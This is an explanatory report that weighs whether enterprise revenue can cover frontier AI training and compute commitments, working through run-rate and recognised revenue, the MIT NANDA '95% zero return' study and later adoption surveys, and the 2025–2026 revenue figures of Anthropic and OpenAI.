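# Whether enterprise AI revenue can justify frontier training spending

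## The revenue, the costs and what "justify" means

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time, and developing one costs billions of dollars. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, pay for this partly with investors' money, and both say that sales, many of them to businesses, will repay it. Critics doubt this because many businesses report little benefit so far from the AI they buy and may stop buying it, and because the developers have signed computing contracts whose total value is many times their current annual sales. Whether the revenue can "justify" the spending depends on the figures and on the meaning of "justify", which covers several questions that can have different answers.

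### How an AI developer earns money

AI developers sell their models most directly by letting other companies connect their own software to them over the internet. These customers pay according to how much text they send and receive, counted in tokens, which are fragments about as long as a short word. A bank that doubles its requests roughly doubles its bill. Subscribers, or their employers, instead pay a fixed monthly fee for an application such as ChatGPT or Claude. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that usage-based sales supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, citing the prospectus for the company's planned share offering.

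Some sales pass through cloud companies, which rent out computing from their own data centres. A firm that already rents from Amazon or Google can buy access to Claude there too, and the cloud company takes a cut. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Amazon and Google, besides being resellers, are Anthropic's two largest suppliers of computing and own part of the company.

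Enterprise revenue comes from organisations that buy AI for their work, and consumer revenue from individuals who buy it for themselves. Employers buy subscriptions and a lone programmer may pay by the token, so the payment method does not show whether revenue is enterprise or consumer. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* cites Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which has paying users of both kinds. Training costs are even harder to divide, because a developer can sell the same model to a bank and to a student, which leaves no separate enterprise training cost to set against enterprise revenue. It therefore makes sense to compare all of a company's revenue with all of its costs, and then work out how much of that revenue comes from businesses.

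### What the money pays for

Training spending is what a company spends to develop models. It includes computing for the final training run and for the experiments before it, many of which yield nothing useful, as well as data and researchers' pay. Most of this money is spent before the model earns anything.

Inference means running a trained model to answer customers' requests. Every answer uses chips and electricity, so the cost rises with sales, whereas an extra copy of an ordinary program costs its seller very little. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compares gross margins, the share of sales left after the direct cost of serving customers. It puts them at 60% to 80% for typical software companies and about 30% for OpenAI in late 2025. OpenAI's margin is lower partly because of people who use ChatGPT without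 paying, who took up 40% to 50% of its inference computing in 2025, according to the same analysis.

Most of the remaining money goes to employees, and some to marketing, offices and lawyers. Epoch AI has estimated from press reports that about 42% of Anthropic's 2025 spending went to research computing, 28% to inference, and 30% to staff and everything else.

### Recognised, run-rate, gross and net

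Recognised revenue means sales recorded in a company's accounts for a period that has ended. If a customer pays $1,200 on 1 October for a year's subscription, the company has the cash at once but can recognise only $300 by the end of December, because it has delivered only three months of service.

Run-rate revenue, also called annualised revenue, scales recent sales up to a full year. If a developer sells $1 million in January, $2 million in February and so on up to $12 million in December, it recognises $78 million for the year, while its run-rate revenue at the end of December is $144 million, twelve times the latest month. Both figures are correct, but the larger one describes a year that has not happened, so comparing it with costs from the year just ended is misleading. If this developer spent $100 million, it lost $22 million, but using run-rate revenue would show a surplus of $44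 million.

To calculate its run-rate revenue, Anthropic multiplies usage charges from a rolling 28-day period by 13 and one month of subscriptions by 12, according to Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic cautions that the result is neither revenue under US accounting rules nor a forecast, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

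Gross and net reporting treat sales made through a partner differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud company, which keeps $20, and the developer spends $40 on computing to answer the requests. Under gross reporting, the developer records $100 of revenue and lists the cloud company's $20 as an expense. Under net reporting, it records $80 of revenue. It has $40 left either way, but ratios that use revenue change. Anthropic publishes its revenue divided by its computing costs in the same period, a ratio it calls compute efficiency. In this example, the ratio would be 2.5 under gross reporting and 2.0 under net.

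Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that Anthropic reports the full value of partner sales as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, and the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Their headline revenues are therefore not directly comparable, but the choice does not affect whether either company covers its costs.

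### Does one model repay its own cost?

"Justify" can mean at least three things. The narrowest meaning treats each model as an investment of its own and asks whether its sales, less the cost of serving them, exceed the cost of developing it. Let D be the development cost, S the monthly sales, C the monthly cost of serving customers, and T the number of months before another model replaces this one. The single-model test is then:

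T × (S − C) > D

Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop, brings in $500 million a month and costs $200 million a month to serve. The remaining $300 million a month repays the development cost in just under seven months. If a rival's better model forces the company to replace it after five months, the company has recovered only $1.5 billion and is $500 million short. If the company cuts the price by a fifth and usage doesn't change, revenue falls to $400 million a month but serving costs stay the same. That leaves $200 million a month, so repayment takes ten months.

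The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, have suggested that their companies' models pass this test. The claim is hard to check because company accounts do not include the quantities in the inequality. OpenAI sells several models at once, so Sevilla and colleagues had to bundle together everything it sold during the four months when GPT-5 was its leading model. Development cost is harder to determine. It might include failed experiments, or earlier models such as o1 that probably contributed to GPT-5's reasoning. Some of the spending on GPT-5 will also benefit its successors.

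The cost of serving is also open to argument. They estimate that OpenAI kept roughly 30% of its sales after paying for inference, but about nothing after also paying for staff, marketing and administration. They think the 30% figure is arguably the better guide to a fast-growing company's long-run profits, since marketing costs typically grow more slowly than sales.

### Does the company cover all its present costs?

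The whole-company test compares everything a company earns in a period with everything it spends, including development of the next model. A company can fail this test even if each of its models earns back its own cost. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes an example from Amodei that uses round numbers and leaves out the cost of serving customers. A model costs $100 million to train in 2023 and brings in $200 million in 2024, but the company also spends $1 billion that year training a successor. The first model has earned twice its cost, but the company loses $800 million in 2024. If the same ratios held in 2025, the company would take in $2 billion, spend $10 billion and lose $8 billion.

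Rapid growth in computing produces these losses. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a developer with a gross margin of 50%. While its total computing stays constant, it can use half to serve customers, and the sales pay for the other half, which goes to research. If it needs three times as much computing next year, half of it for customers, and wants to use that same amount for research this year, the research alone would take one and a half times all the computing it has today.

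One objection to Amodei's way of counting is that a developer has little choice about building the next model. Dubach raises the worry that if the leading companies stop, open-source alternatives will catch up and offer equivalent capabilities much more cheaply. Sevilla and colleagues likewise compare frontier models to infrastructure that loses its value fast. On this view the next model is closer to upkeep than to expansion, and leaving it out of the calculation makes the business look healthier than it is. The objection weakens if development costs eventually grow more slowly than sales. Nobody knows yet whether they will, and much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics is about this question.

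Operating profit, which is revenue less the costs of running the business, including research, before interest and tax, is the natural measure for the whole-company test. Net profit can mislead. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but Franzen traced about $72.4 billion of it to non-cash changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments. The operating loss was $693 million. Companies also publish "adjusted" operating profits that exclude the cost of paying employees in shares. Those shares dilute existing owners' stakes, so a company that makes only an adjusted profit has not yet covered all its costs.

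### Can future sales pay for computing already ordered?

A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease computing capacity in future years, and the developer often has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The commitments test is whether future revenue will cover these contracts. Developers sign them before they know their sales because building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years, according to Fortune's (2026) account of Amodei's reasoning. They can also rent capacity at short notice, but this "currently costs significantly more" than comparable computing under multi-year contracts, according to Anthropic's amended prospectus, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

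Suppose a developer with sales of $4 billion a year commits to buying $10 billion of computing a year, starting in two years. By then, its sales must reach two and a half times their current level just to cover that bill. If they only double, the developer will be $2 billion a year short before paying any salaries. Ordering too little computing is also a risk, because if demand grows fivefold, the developer will have to turn customers away or rent more at short notice.

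The stated size of a commitment is a poor guide to its risk. Payments may be spread over many years, and some of the computing will serve customers whose payments help cover its cost. Cancellation terms also vary. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that 70% by value of the main computing deals in Anthropic's prospectus were non-cancellable. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describe an agreement with SpaceX that either side can end on 90 days' notice.

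Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce usage or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic itself is committed to billions of dollars in compute spending. The company has been trying to reduce this mismatch by offering discounts to enterprise customers who accept multi-year deals with a fixed minimum spend.

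### Investors' money is a separate matter

A company can keep failing the whole-company test for years if investors fund its losses. Sevilla and colleagues cite the precedent of Uber, which accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. These investors are betting on later profits, and may be right to, but treating their willingness as evidence that revenue covers costs, or will, would be circular. A company can also fail the test without being close to running out of cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand.

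Funding and revenue are harder to separate when an investor is also a customer. About 9% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue came from two of its investors, Microsoft and SoftBank, according to Cape Fear Advisors' summary of reported accounts. Those sales count as revenue, but they are weaker evidence of independent demand than sales to other customers.

### Where customers' returns come in

A customer's return is what it gains from using AI, through lower costs or higher sales, minus what it pays the developer. That payment is the developer's revenue. If two firms each spend $1 million on the same tool, and one saves $3 million while the other saves nothing, the developer records $2 million in revenue. The firm that saved nothing can stop paying when its contract comes up for renewal, or sooner if it pays by usage. Customers' returns therefore affect whether the developer's current revenue will last.

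Fast-rising sales are compatible with the 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project, which said that 95% of organisations got no return from generative AI. Organisations usually begin with a pilot, a limited trial before they decide whether to use a tool widely, and they pay for pilots that fail as well as those that reach production, meaning regular use in real work. A wave of unsuccessful pilots can therefore sustain a developer's revenue for a while.

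Net revenue retention partly links the two kinds of evidence. It is what a group of customers spends now as a percentage of what the same group spent a year earlier, including those who have since left. If the group spent $10 million last year and spends $12 million now, the figure is 120%. Customers who have had a year to judge the product are, together, spending more on it. But they may still be expanding their trials or using products that need more computing for each task, so a high figure does not prove that they profit.

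Large returns for customers would not guarantee profits for developers either. When several companies offer models of similar quality, competition pushes prices down and customers keep more of the gain. Kahn notes that Anthropic's prospectus lists lower token prices among its risks. Amodei has raised a similar question about medicine, where drug companies and AI companies would have to share the proceeds of any breakthrough. In the long run, customers will pay no more for AI than they gain from it, and competition determines how far below that limit the price settles.

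## What the MIT report and later surveys show about customers' returns

In August 2025, Forbes, Fortune and many other outlets reported that 95% of companies' AI projects were failing, based on a 26-page MIT report dated July 2025. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks the coverage contributed to a fall in the Nasdaq share index. The report supports a much narrower claim than the headlines, and later surveys with far larger samples are more informative.

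### How the authors gathered their evidence

Challapally, Pease and colleagues wrote *The GenAI Divide* (2025) with NANDA, an MIT project that develops ways for AI agents to find and deal with one another. Between January and June 2025 they reviewed more than 300 public AI initiatives, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. They call the findings preliminary and warn that organisations willing to discuss their difficulties with AI may differ from those that declined.

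The MIT report defines success in two ways. In the appendix on methods, a tool succeeds if the organisation moves it beyond the pilot and has measurable indicators of its performance. A note beside the main chart gives a stricter definition, under which users or executives must have remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity, profit and loss, or both. A tool that saves each user ten minutes a day could meet the first definition but not the second.

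The MIT report measured return on investment six months after the pilot. The research ended in June 2025, so a pilot had to end by about December 2024 to be tracked for the full six months. According to the report, companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue took nine months or longer to go from pilot to full implementation, so many of them would still have been introducing a tool when their return was measured. The report acknowledges that six months may be too short for complex systems and may understate success.

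### What the 95% refers to

The MIT report's 95% and 5% figures refer to organisations in one place, pilots in another and tools in a third. According to its summary, 95% of organisations are getting "zero return" on $30–40 billion of investment. Two sentences later, the summary reports that 5% of "integrated AI pilots" produce millions in value, while the vast majority have no measurable effect on profit and loss. A pilot that saves $200,000 a year fits neither description. A later chapter reports that only 5% of custom enterprise tools reach production and calls this a 95% failure rate.

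These are different claims. If a company runs ten pilots and profits from one, 90% of its pilots have failed, but it still counts as an organisation with a return. Another company may abandon its only custom tool and still gain from its employees' use of ChatGPT.

The MIT report gives data only for custom tools, which a company builds or buys for a particular job, such as reviewing contracts. Its chart shows what share of organisations reached each stage and compares custom tools with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

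| Type of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented | Successes as a share of those that piloted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Custom tools | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

The 5% is a share of all organisations, including the 80% that never piloted a custom tool. Among those that did, a quarter succeeded. Wiblin makes this correction and considers a quarter impressive, given the high bar for success and the weakness of 2024's models. But he also says that a quarter of custom applications rapidly turned a profit, which the chart does not show. It counts organisations rather than applications, so a company that piloted eight tools and kept one is a success. A productivity gain also counts as success, even if profit did not rise.

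Neither the 5% nor the 25% is precise. According to the MIT report, the chart is based on individual interviews, and sample sizes vary by category. The software engineer Sean Goedecke takes this to mean that the figure may come from only some of the 52 organisations. Even if all 52 answered, 5% is two or three of them and 20% is about ten. The usual 95% confidence interval for three successes among ten organisations runs from about 7% to 65%, and it assumes a random sample, which this was not.

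### Chatbots and unofficial use

Four in five organisations that piloted a general-purpose chatbot later implemented it. (The report gives about 83%, probably from unrounded figures.) Only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription, but at more than 90% of them workers regularly used personal AI accounts for their jobs, often without the IT department's knowledge. One corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a specialised contract-analysis tool, but she kept going back to ChatGPT for drafting because she could refine its answers until they were right.

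Challapally and colleagues give chatbots little weight because these tools mainly make individuals more productive and have no visible effect on profit and loss. Wiblin replies that a competently managed company with more productive staff can sell more or hire fewer people. Some of the gain may well be lost if employees spend the time they save on work of little value. That would justify expecting a small return from chatbots, but Challapally and colleagues did not measure it, and their summary puts the return at zero.

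Custom tools often run on a frontier developer's model, so when a tool fails, the developer loses that usage. But the developer may gain subscriptions if the intended users turn to ChatGPT or Claude instead, possibly paying for it themselves.

### Why pilots stalled, according to the authors

Challapally and colleagues blame a "learning gap", meaning that most custom tools do not retain feedback, adapt to context or fit the way people already work. The lawyer who liked ChatGPT for first drafts would not use it for sensitive contracts because it did not retain her clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes. 70% of users said they would give quick tasks such as emails to AI rather than to a junior colleague, but only 10% said the same of projects lasting several weeks.

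The participants' ranking of barriers only partly fits this explanation. They rated unwillingness to adopt new tools as the most frequent obstacle and the quality of the model's output as the second. People may be reluctant because the tools never improve, but they are also reluctant to adopt most new office software.

The MIT report also advises companies to buy rather than build, because tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, against about 33% for tools built in-house. These rates are hard to reconcile with the chart, since any mix of the two approaches would give an overall rate between 33% and 67%, which is above the chart's 25% and far above 5%. Some of the gap may arise because these rates count a deployed tool as a success even if it has no marked effect.

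These figures may show how successful deployments were split between the two approaches rather than how often each approach succeeded. The table's heading is "% of Deployments", and its two entries, 66% and 33%, add up to nearly 100%. Calculating a success rate would require the number of attempts, and the MIT report says precise data on that is lacking. It also cautions that companies that choose outside partners may simply be better at buying technology.

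Some organisations did report large gains, saving $2 million to $10 million a year by ending outsourcing contracts for customer service and document processing, or cutting spending on outside creative agencies by 30%. Most of these savings came from paying other firms less, and the organisations' own staffing changed little.

### Criticisms and replies

Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, read the report several times and couldn't find where the 95% came from. His *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* (2025) points out that the authors list an interview question about measurable return on investment but never give the answers. If 95% of interviewees had reported no return, he would expect the authors to say so. He called on NANDA to release its data or retract the report. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*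 (2025) adds that the authors disclosed very little about whom they interviewed or how they collected the data.

This criticism is hard to answer from the text of the MIT report, which is also careless on simpler points. The report gives sales and marketing's share of AI budgets as 50% in one passage and about 70% a few lines later. Both figures come from asking executives to divide a hypothetical $100.

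Critics also object that the MIT report gave no credit for gains outside profit and loss. That is true of the "zero return" claim, but the chart's definition of success accepts productivity gains. The more serious problem is that the report treats projects that fall short of that definition as having zero return. As Werbach notes, a tool without a "marked and sustained" effect may still have some effect. Wiblin lists other projects that would count as failures, including one that breaks even and one that will become profitable next year.

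The authors' own work is another reason for caution. According to Wiblin, all four were developing or selling AI agent technology, and they concluded that businesses needed agents with memory, preferably from an outside supplier. They name NANDA among the frameworks that will help companies succeed. The report describes NANDA's work in its acknowledgements, so the connection was not secret, but it has no conflict-of-interest statement. This interest does not make the interviews false, but it gave the authors a reason to interpret them as showing that missing memory was the main problem.

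Ramesh Raskar and Pradyumna Chari, the report's two MIT authors, did not reply to written questions about how they conducted the study. In December 2025 Kimberly Allen, MIT's executive director of media relations, confirmed that MIT investigators had taken part and said the report was unpublished and had not been peer-reviewed.

Werbach thought there were good reasons to wonder whether returns justified the investment, and he did not conclude that AI projects were succeeding. The MIT report is best read as an interview study from early 2025, in which custom tools often stalled and general chatbots spread quickly. It cannot be used to estimate how many organisations profit from AI.

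### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has the most representative sample. Every two weeks, the bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). It asks whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the previous two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied, reports that 25.0% had in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, up from 17.3% a year earlier.

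The bureau has changed the question twice. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out tasks such as drafting emails. In September 2025, before that change, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the survey's results that seemed to show large companies using AI less. Willison found that, under the broader question, about 30% of companies with at least 250 employees reported using AI by February 2026 and about 40% by October. In October 2026, following an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" and included a reminder of the old name. The national figure barely moved, from 24.6% just before the change to 24.2% just after.

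AI use varies widely by industry. In spring 2026 it was about 40% in the information sector, 34% in finance and insurance and 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Payment data give a higher adoption figure. Ramp, which provides businesses with payment cards and expense software, counts a customer as an adopter if it paid for any AI product during the month. The investor Nathan Benaich reports in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) that 55.9% of a sample of more than 85,000 US businesses met this definition in September 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents this as more than half of all businesses, but the sample contains only Ramp's customers. Ramp's data also omit free tools and AI products bought outside Ramp.

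Ramp also tracks these businesses' AI spending, which reached a new peak in October 2026 but rose only 1.65% from September (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). At that pace, spending would grow about 22% in a year. One month is weak evidence of a trend, though Kharazian had already described signs that assumptions of rapid growth were no longer holding.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what each survey counts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but weighting firms by headcount raises the figure to 32%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work in November 2025. The Atlanta Fed's business survey gave a figure of about 78% at around the same time. *Every AI Adoption Number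 Is True* (Brown, 2026) explains that this survey also weights firms by headcount, so when one executive reports some use, the company's whole workforce is counted.

Wharton's *Accountable Acceleration* (Korst, 2025) likewise described everyday use of AI as "now mainstream" in October 2025, weeks before the Census Bureau's figure of 17.3%. It covered large enterprises, while most American businesses are small. Employment-weighted figures are probably the better guide to developers' revenue, because a bank with 40,000 staff can buy far more AI than a landscaping company with ten.

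### How many report a return

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, and 37% said it had some positive effect on operating profit, according to Benaich. More than a third of respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, so the sample leans towards companies with the money and staff to adopt AI. Far more respondents reported a benefit than "95% zero return" would imply, but the effect may be very small, and most respondents did not report one.

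*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper published in February and revised in March, reports gloomier results. It draws on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of firms actively used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Some of those executives worked at firms that didn't use AI. If all the reported effects came from firms that did, about one in seven executives at those firms reported an effect.

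The three-year period includes a long stretch when the tools were much weaker, and the executives were more hopeful about the next three years. On average they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. For a firm that pays $100,000 a year per employee, doing the same work with 1.4% less labour would save about $1,400 per employee a year. That would cover a $20-a-month chatbot subscription almost six times over, but not usage charges of $500 a month for every employee. If executives' expectations are right, the average firm can afford to give everyone a chatbot, but would have to limit heavier use to jobs where the gain is well above average.

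### Why use, reported returns and measured profit differ

Suppose a company buys each of its 100 employees a $20-a-month subscription, which costs $24,000 a year, and each person saves an hour a week. The Census Bureau would count the company as a user, as it would if only one employee had opened the tool once in the past two weeks. A manager who values the saved time at $50 an hour would estimate a gain of $240,000 over 48 working weeks and would probably report a good return. But the company's accounts would show only the $24,000 cost until it used the spare hours to take on more work or left a vacancy unfilled.

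Self-reported returns can be too high or too low. Managers who chose a tool have a reason to rate it well, and may credit it with growth that would have happened anyway. They can also miss real gains. A procurement executive at a pharmaceutical company told Challapally and colleagues that helping the team work faster would not directly raise revenue or measurably cut costs, which made the purchase hard to justify to the chief executive.

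To measure the profit AI adds, a company has to compare its results with what they would have been without it. Benaich recommends testing AI on a defined task against the previous method under similar conditions, and including the cost of human review and error correction. The McKinsey and NBER surveys do neither, since both rely on what respondents believe about their own organisations. There are therefore still no reliable figures for the profit AI adds across many companies, even though hundreds of thousands of businesses have been surveyed about their use of it.

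Buyers rarely wait for figures on returns before renewing a contract. A manager who believes a tool saves time may keep paying for it for years. This is one reason developers' sales can grow while most executives see no effect on productivity.

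## What OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and from whom

Anthropic's run-rate revenue had just passed $5 billion in August 2025, up from about $1 billion at the start of the year, according to its funding announcement (Anthropic, 2025). It reached $81 billion by the end of October 2026, and OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November. Neither company has yet sold as much in a year as its run rate implies, but recognised revenue has also multiplied at both. The filings for Anthropic's November 2026 share offering show in some detail who pays it.

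### Anthropic's recognised revenue

Anthropic began selling Claude in 2023 and recognised revenue of $41 million that year, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Rijo's report on the prospectus. It recognised $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, more than in the entire first half, according to unaudited figures in an amended filing in November.

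In the table below, revenue for the last quarter of 2025 is the year's total minus revenue for the first nine months. The last two columns are calculated from the revenue figures.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $0.79bn | 109% | $0.41bn |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38bn | 76% | $0.60bn |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04bn | 48% | $0.66bn |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73bn | 132% | $2.69bn |
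| Q2 2026 | $11.56bn | 144% | $6.82bn |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96bn | 47% | $5.40bn |

Quarterly growth fell from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Cape Fear Advisors noted that the third quarter was also the first on record to add less revenue than the one before. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply sales by 4.6 in a year. It is too early to call this a lasting slowdown, because growth also dropped to 48% at the end of 2025, just before the two fastest quarters in the table.

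Mowshowitz attributes the weak quarter mainly to Anthropic's models losing ground to competitors. He says users disliked several versions of Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons. Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Anthropic estimates that the cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the company research firm Sacra. Without the cuts, growth would have been about 52%.

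Models released in the six months to 30 September earned more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The figure shows that customers move quickly to the latest model, so each one may have little time to earn back its development cost. If Anthropic had released nothing new, though, customers would probably have kept using older models, at least for a while.

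### How $17 billion a quarter becomes an $81 billion run-rate

Usage charges supplied 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions supplied 21%. If the same split held in October, the annualized figure of $81 billion would be the sum of about $4.9 billion in usage charges over 28 days, multiplied by 13, and $1.4 billion in subscriptions over a month, multiplied by 12.

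Yicai's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) puts the October figure $10 billion above the one for 30 September, so the September run-rate was about $71 billion. That is about 5% more than four times third-quarter revenue ($67.8 billion), because the run-rate reflects only the end of the quarter, when sales were above the quarter's average. The September run-rate is also consistent with the figure of more than $65 billion in Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), which Sacra dates to July.

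A September run-rate above $100 billion would not fit these accounts. It would require sales of about $8.3 billion in September, nearly half the quarter's revenue. July's run-rate implies sales of about $5.4 billion, which would leave $3.2 billion for August. Sales would have had to fall by two-fifths in August and then more than double in September.

The run-rate therefore rose by about $6 billion between July and the end of September, and by $10 billion in October. October's increase was 14%, a monthly pace that would multiply the run-rate almost fivefold in a year. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, notes that the same filing includes a warning that growth may slow sharply.

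### OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI is a private company, and its figures come from leaks and its own selective statements. The most reliable figure is its 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion, which comes from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, according to Cape Fear Advisors. That was nearly three times Anthropic's revenue for the same year. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reported revenue of about $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, almost triple the year-earlier figure but well below Anthropic's $17 billion.

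OpenAI's run-rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below internal expectations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, takes these figures from a Wall Street Journal report, which partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model. A 20% shortfall implies that OpenAI had expected about $62 billion. The company told Forlini that it was "rapidly growing".

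OpenAI's run-rate is harder to reconcile with its quarterly revenue than Anthropic's is. The quarter's $10 billion annualizes to $40 billion, but the September run-rate was $50 billion, 25% higher. Very fast growth during the quarter could explain the gap. If monthly sales had risen in equal steps from $2.5 billion in July to $4.2 billion in September, they would have totaled about $10 billion and ended at a run-rate of about $50 billion. Growth would then have stopped almost immediately. Alternatively, OpenAI may annualize an unusually good period, or include sales that its accounts treat differently. It declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure, and some companies annualize a single day's sales.

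### The $70 billion figure

In September 2026, many outlets reported that OpenAI's revenue run-rate was $70 billion. The figure came from OpenAI, which counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does, because investors wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's (Mills, *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication*, The Irish Times, 2026). OpenAI's usual method gave a run-rate of $50 billion. The correction in October reflected this difference in method, not a loss of customers.

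The adjustment is surprisingly large. If partners keep all of the extra $20 billion, their share is about 29% of what they sell, even if every dollar of the $70 billion passes through them. OpenAI sells many subscriptions directly, so the partners' actual share would have to be higher. The $50 billion figure is better for judging whether OpenAI's sales cover its costs, because money it never receives can't pay for training.

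Anthropic's headline revenue has the same weakness, though probably to a lesser degree. Nearly half of its revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Franzen reports that Anthropic spent a total of $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026. If that total includes the marketplaces' fees, they were at most 19% of revenue, and reporting revenue net of those fees would have reduced the first half's $16.3 billion to no less than $13.1 billion.

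Applying the same 19% to September gives a rough comparison. Anthropic's run-rate was $71 billion and OpenAI's $70 billion with partner sales counted in full, practically a tie. After subtracting partners' fees, Anthropic's was at least $57 billion and OpenAI's was $50 billion. Anthropic's run-rate then grew in October while OpenAI's stayed flat, so Anthropic's lead no longer depends on the accounting method.

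### Businesses and consumers

Several analysts, including Futurum Group in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* and the financial data firm PitchBook (2026), estimate that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Both estimates predate the public filing, but figures in the filing support them. According to Sacra, 74% of revenue came from customers who each spent at least $100,000 over the 12 months to September 2026, and hardly any individual spends that much. The rest came from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid an average of about $230 each. A year of Claude's basic paid plan costs $240, so many of these customers are probably individuals, though some must be small firms.

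OpenAI depends more on consumers than Anthropic does. InterCapital, an investment firm, calls OpenAI's revenue consumer-dominated but gives no percentage. OpenAI said that its enterprise run-rate doubled in the third quarter of 2026 but didn't give the amount. The company's total revenue did not grow in October or November, so if OpenAI's claim is right, either sales to businesses stopped growing after the third quarter or revenue from consumers and advertising shrank.

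Anthropic is a better test than OpenAI of whether enterprise sales can pay for frontier models, because its revenue depends mostly on what companies will pay. A fall in OpenAI's revenue might reflect weaker demand from students and hobbyists.

### Who pays Anthropic

More than 11,900 Anthropic customers each spent at least $100,000 in the 12 months to 30 September 2026. More than 1,900 of them spent at least $1 million, and about 250 spent at least $10 million. Together, the 11,900 spent $26.1 billion, an average of $2.2 million each. They are a small minority of Anthropic's customers, equal to about 4% of the 300,000 businesses it said it served in September 2025.

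The five biggest customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each, and none supplied more than 10%. Their share seems to be falling. The top five supplied 21% of third-quarter revenue, down from about 29% in the first half if the same five customers led throughout.

Anthropic depended on even fewer customers in 2025. Two unnamed companies each supplied 12% of that year's revenue, or about $550 million, according to a leaked draft prospectus described in *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026). Some investors guessed they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools, but nobody has confirmed this. Both tools let users choose between Claude and rival models, so much of their spending on Claude could quickly move to Anthropic's competitors.

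Application companies also have a reason to leave Anthropic that is unrelated to Claude's quality, which is that Anthropic may compete with them. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. As Anthropic adds products for lawyers, bankers and programmers, it competes with more of its own customers.

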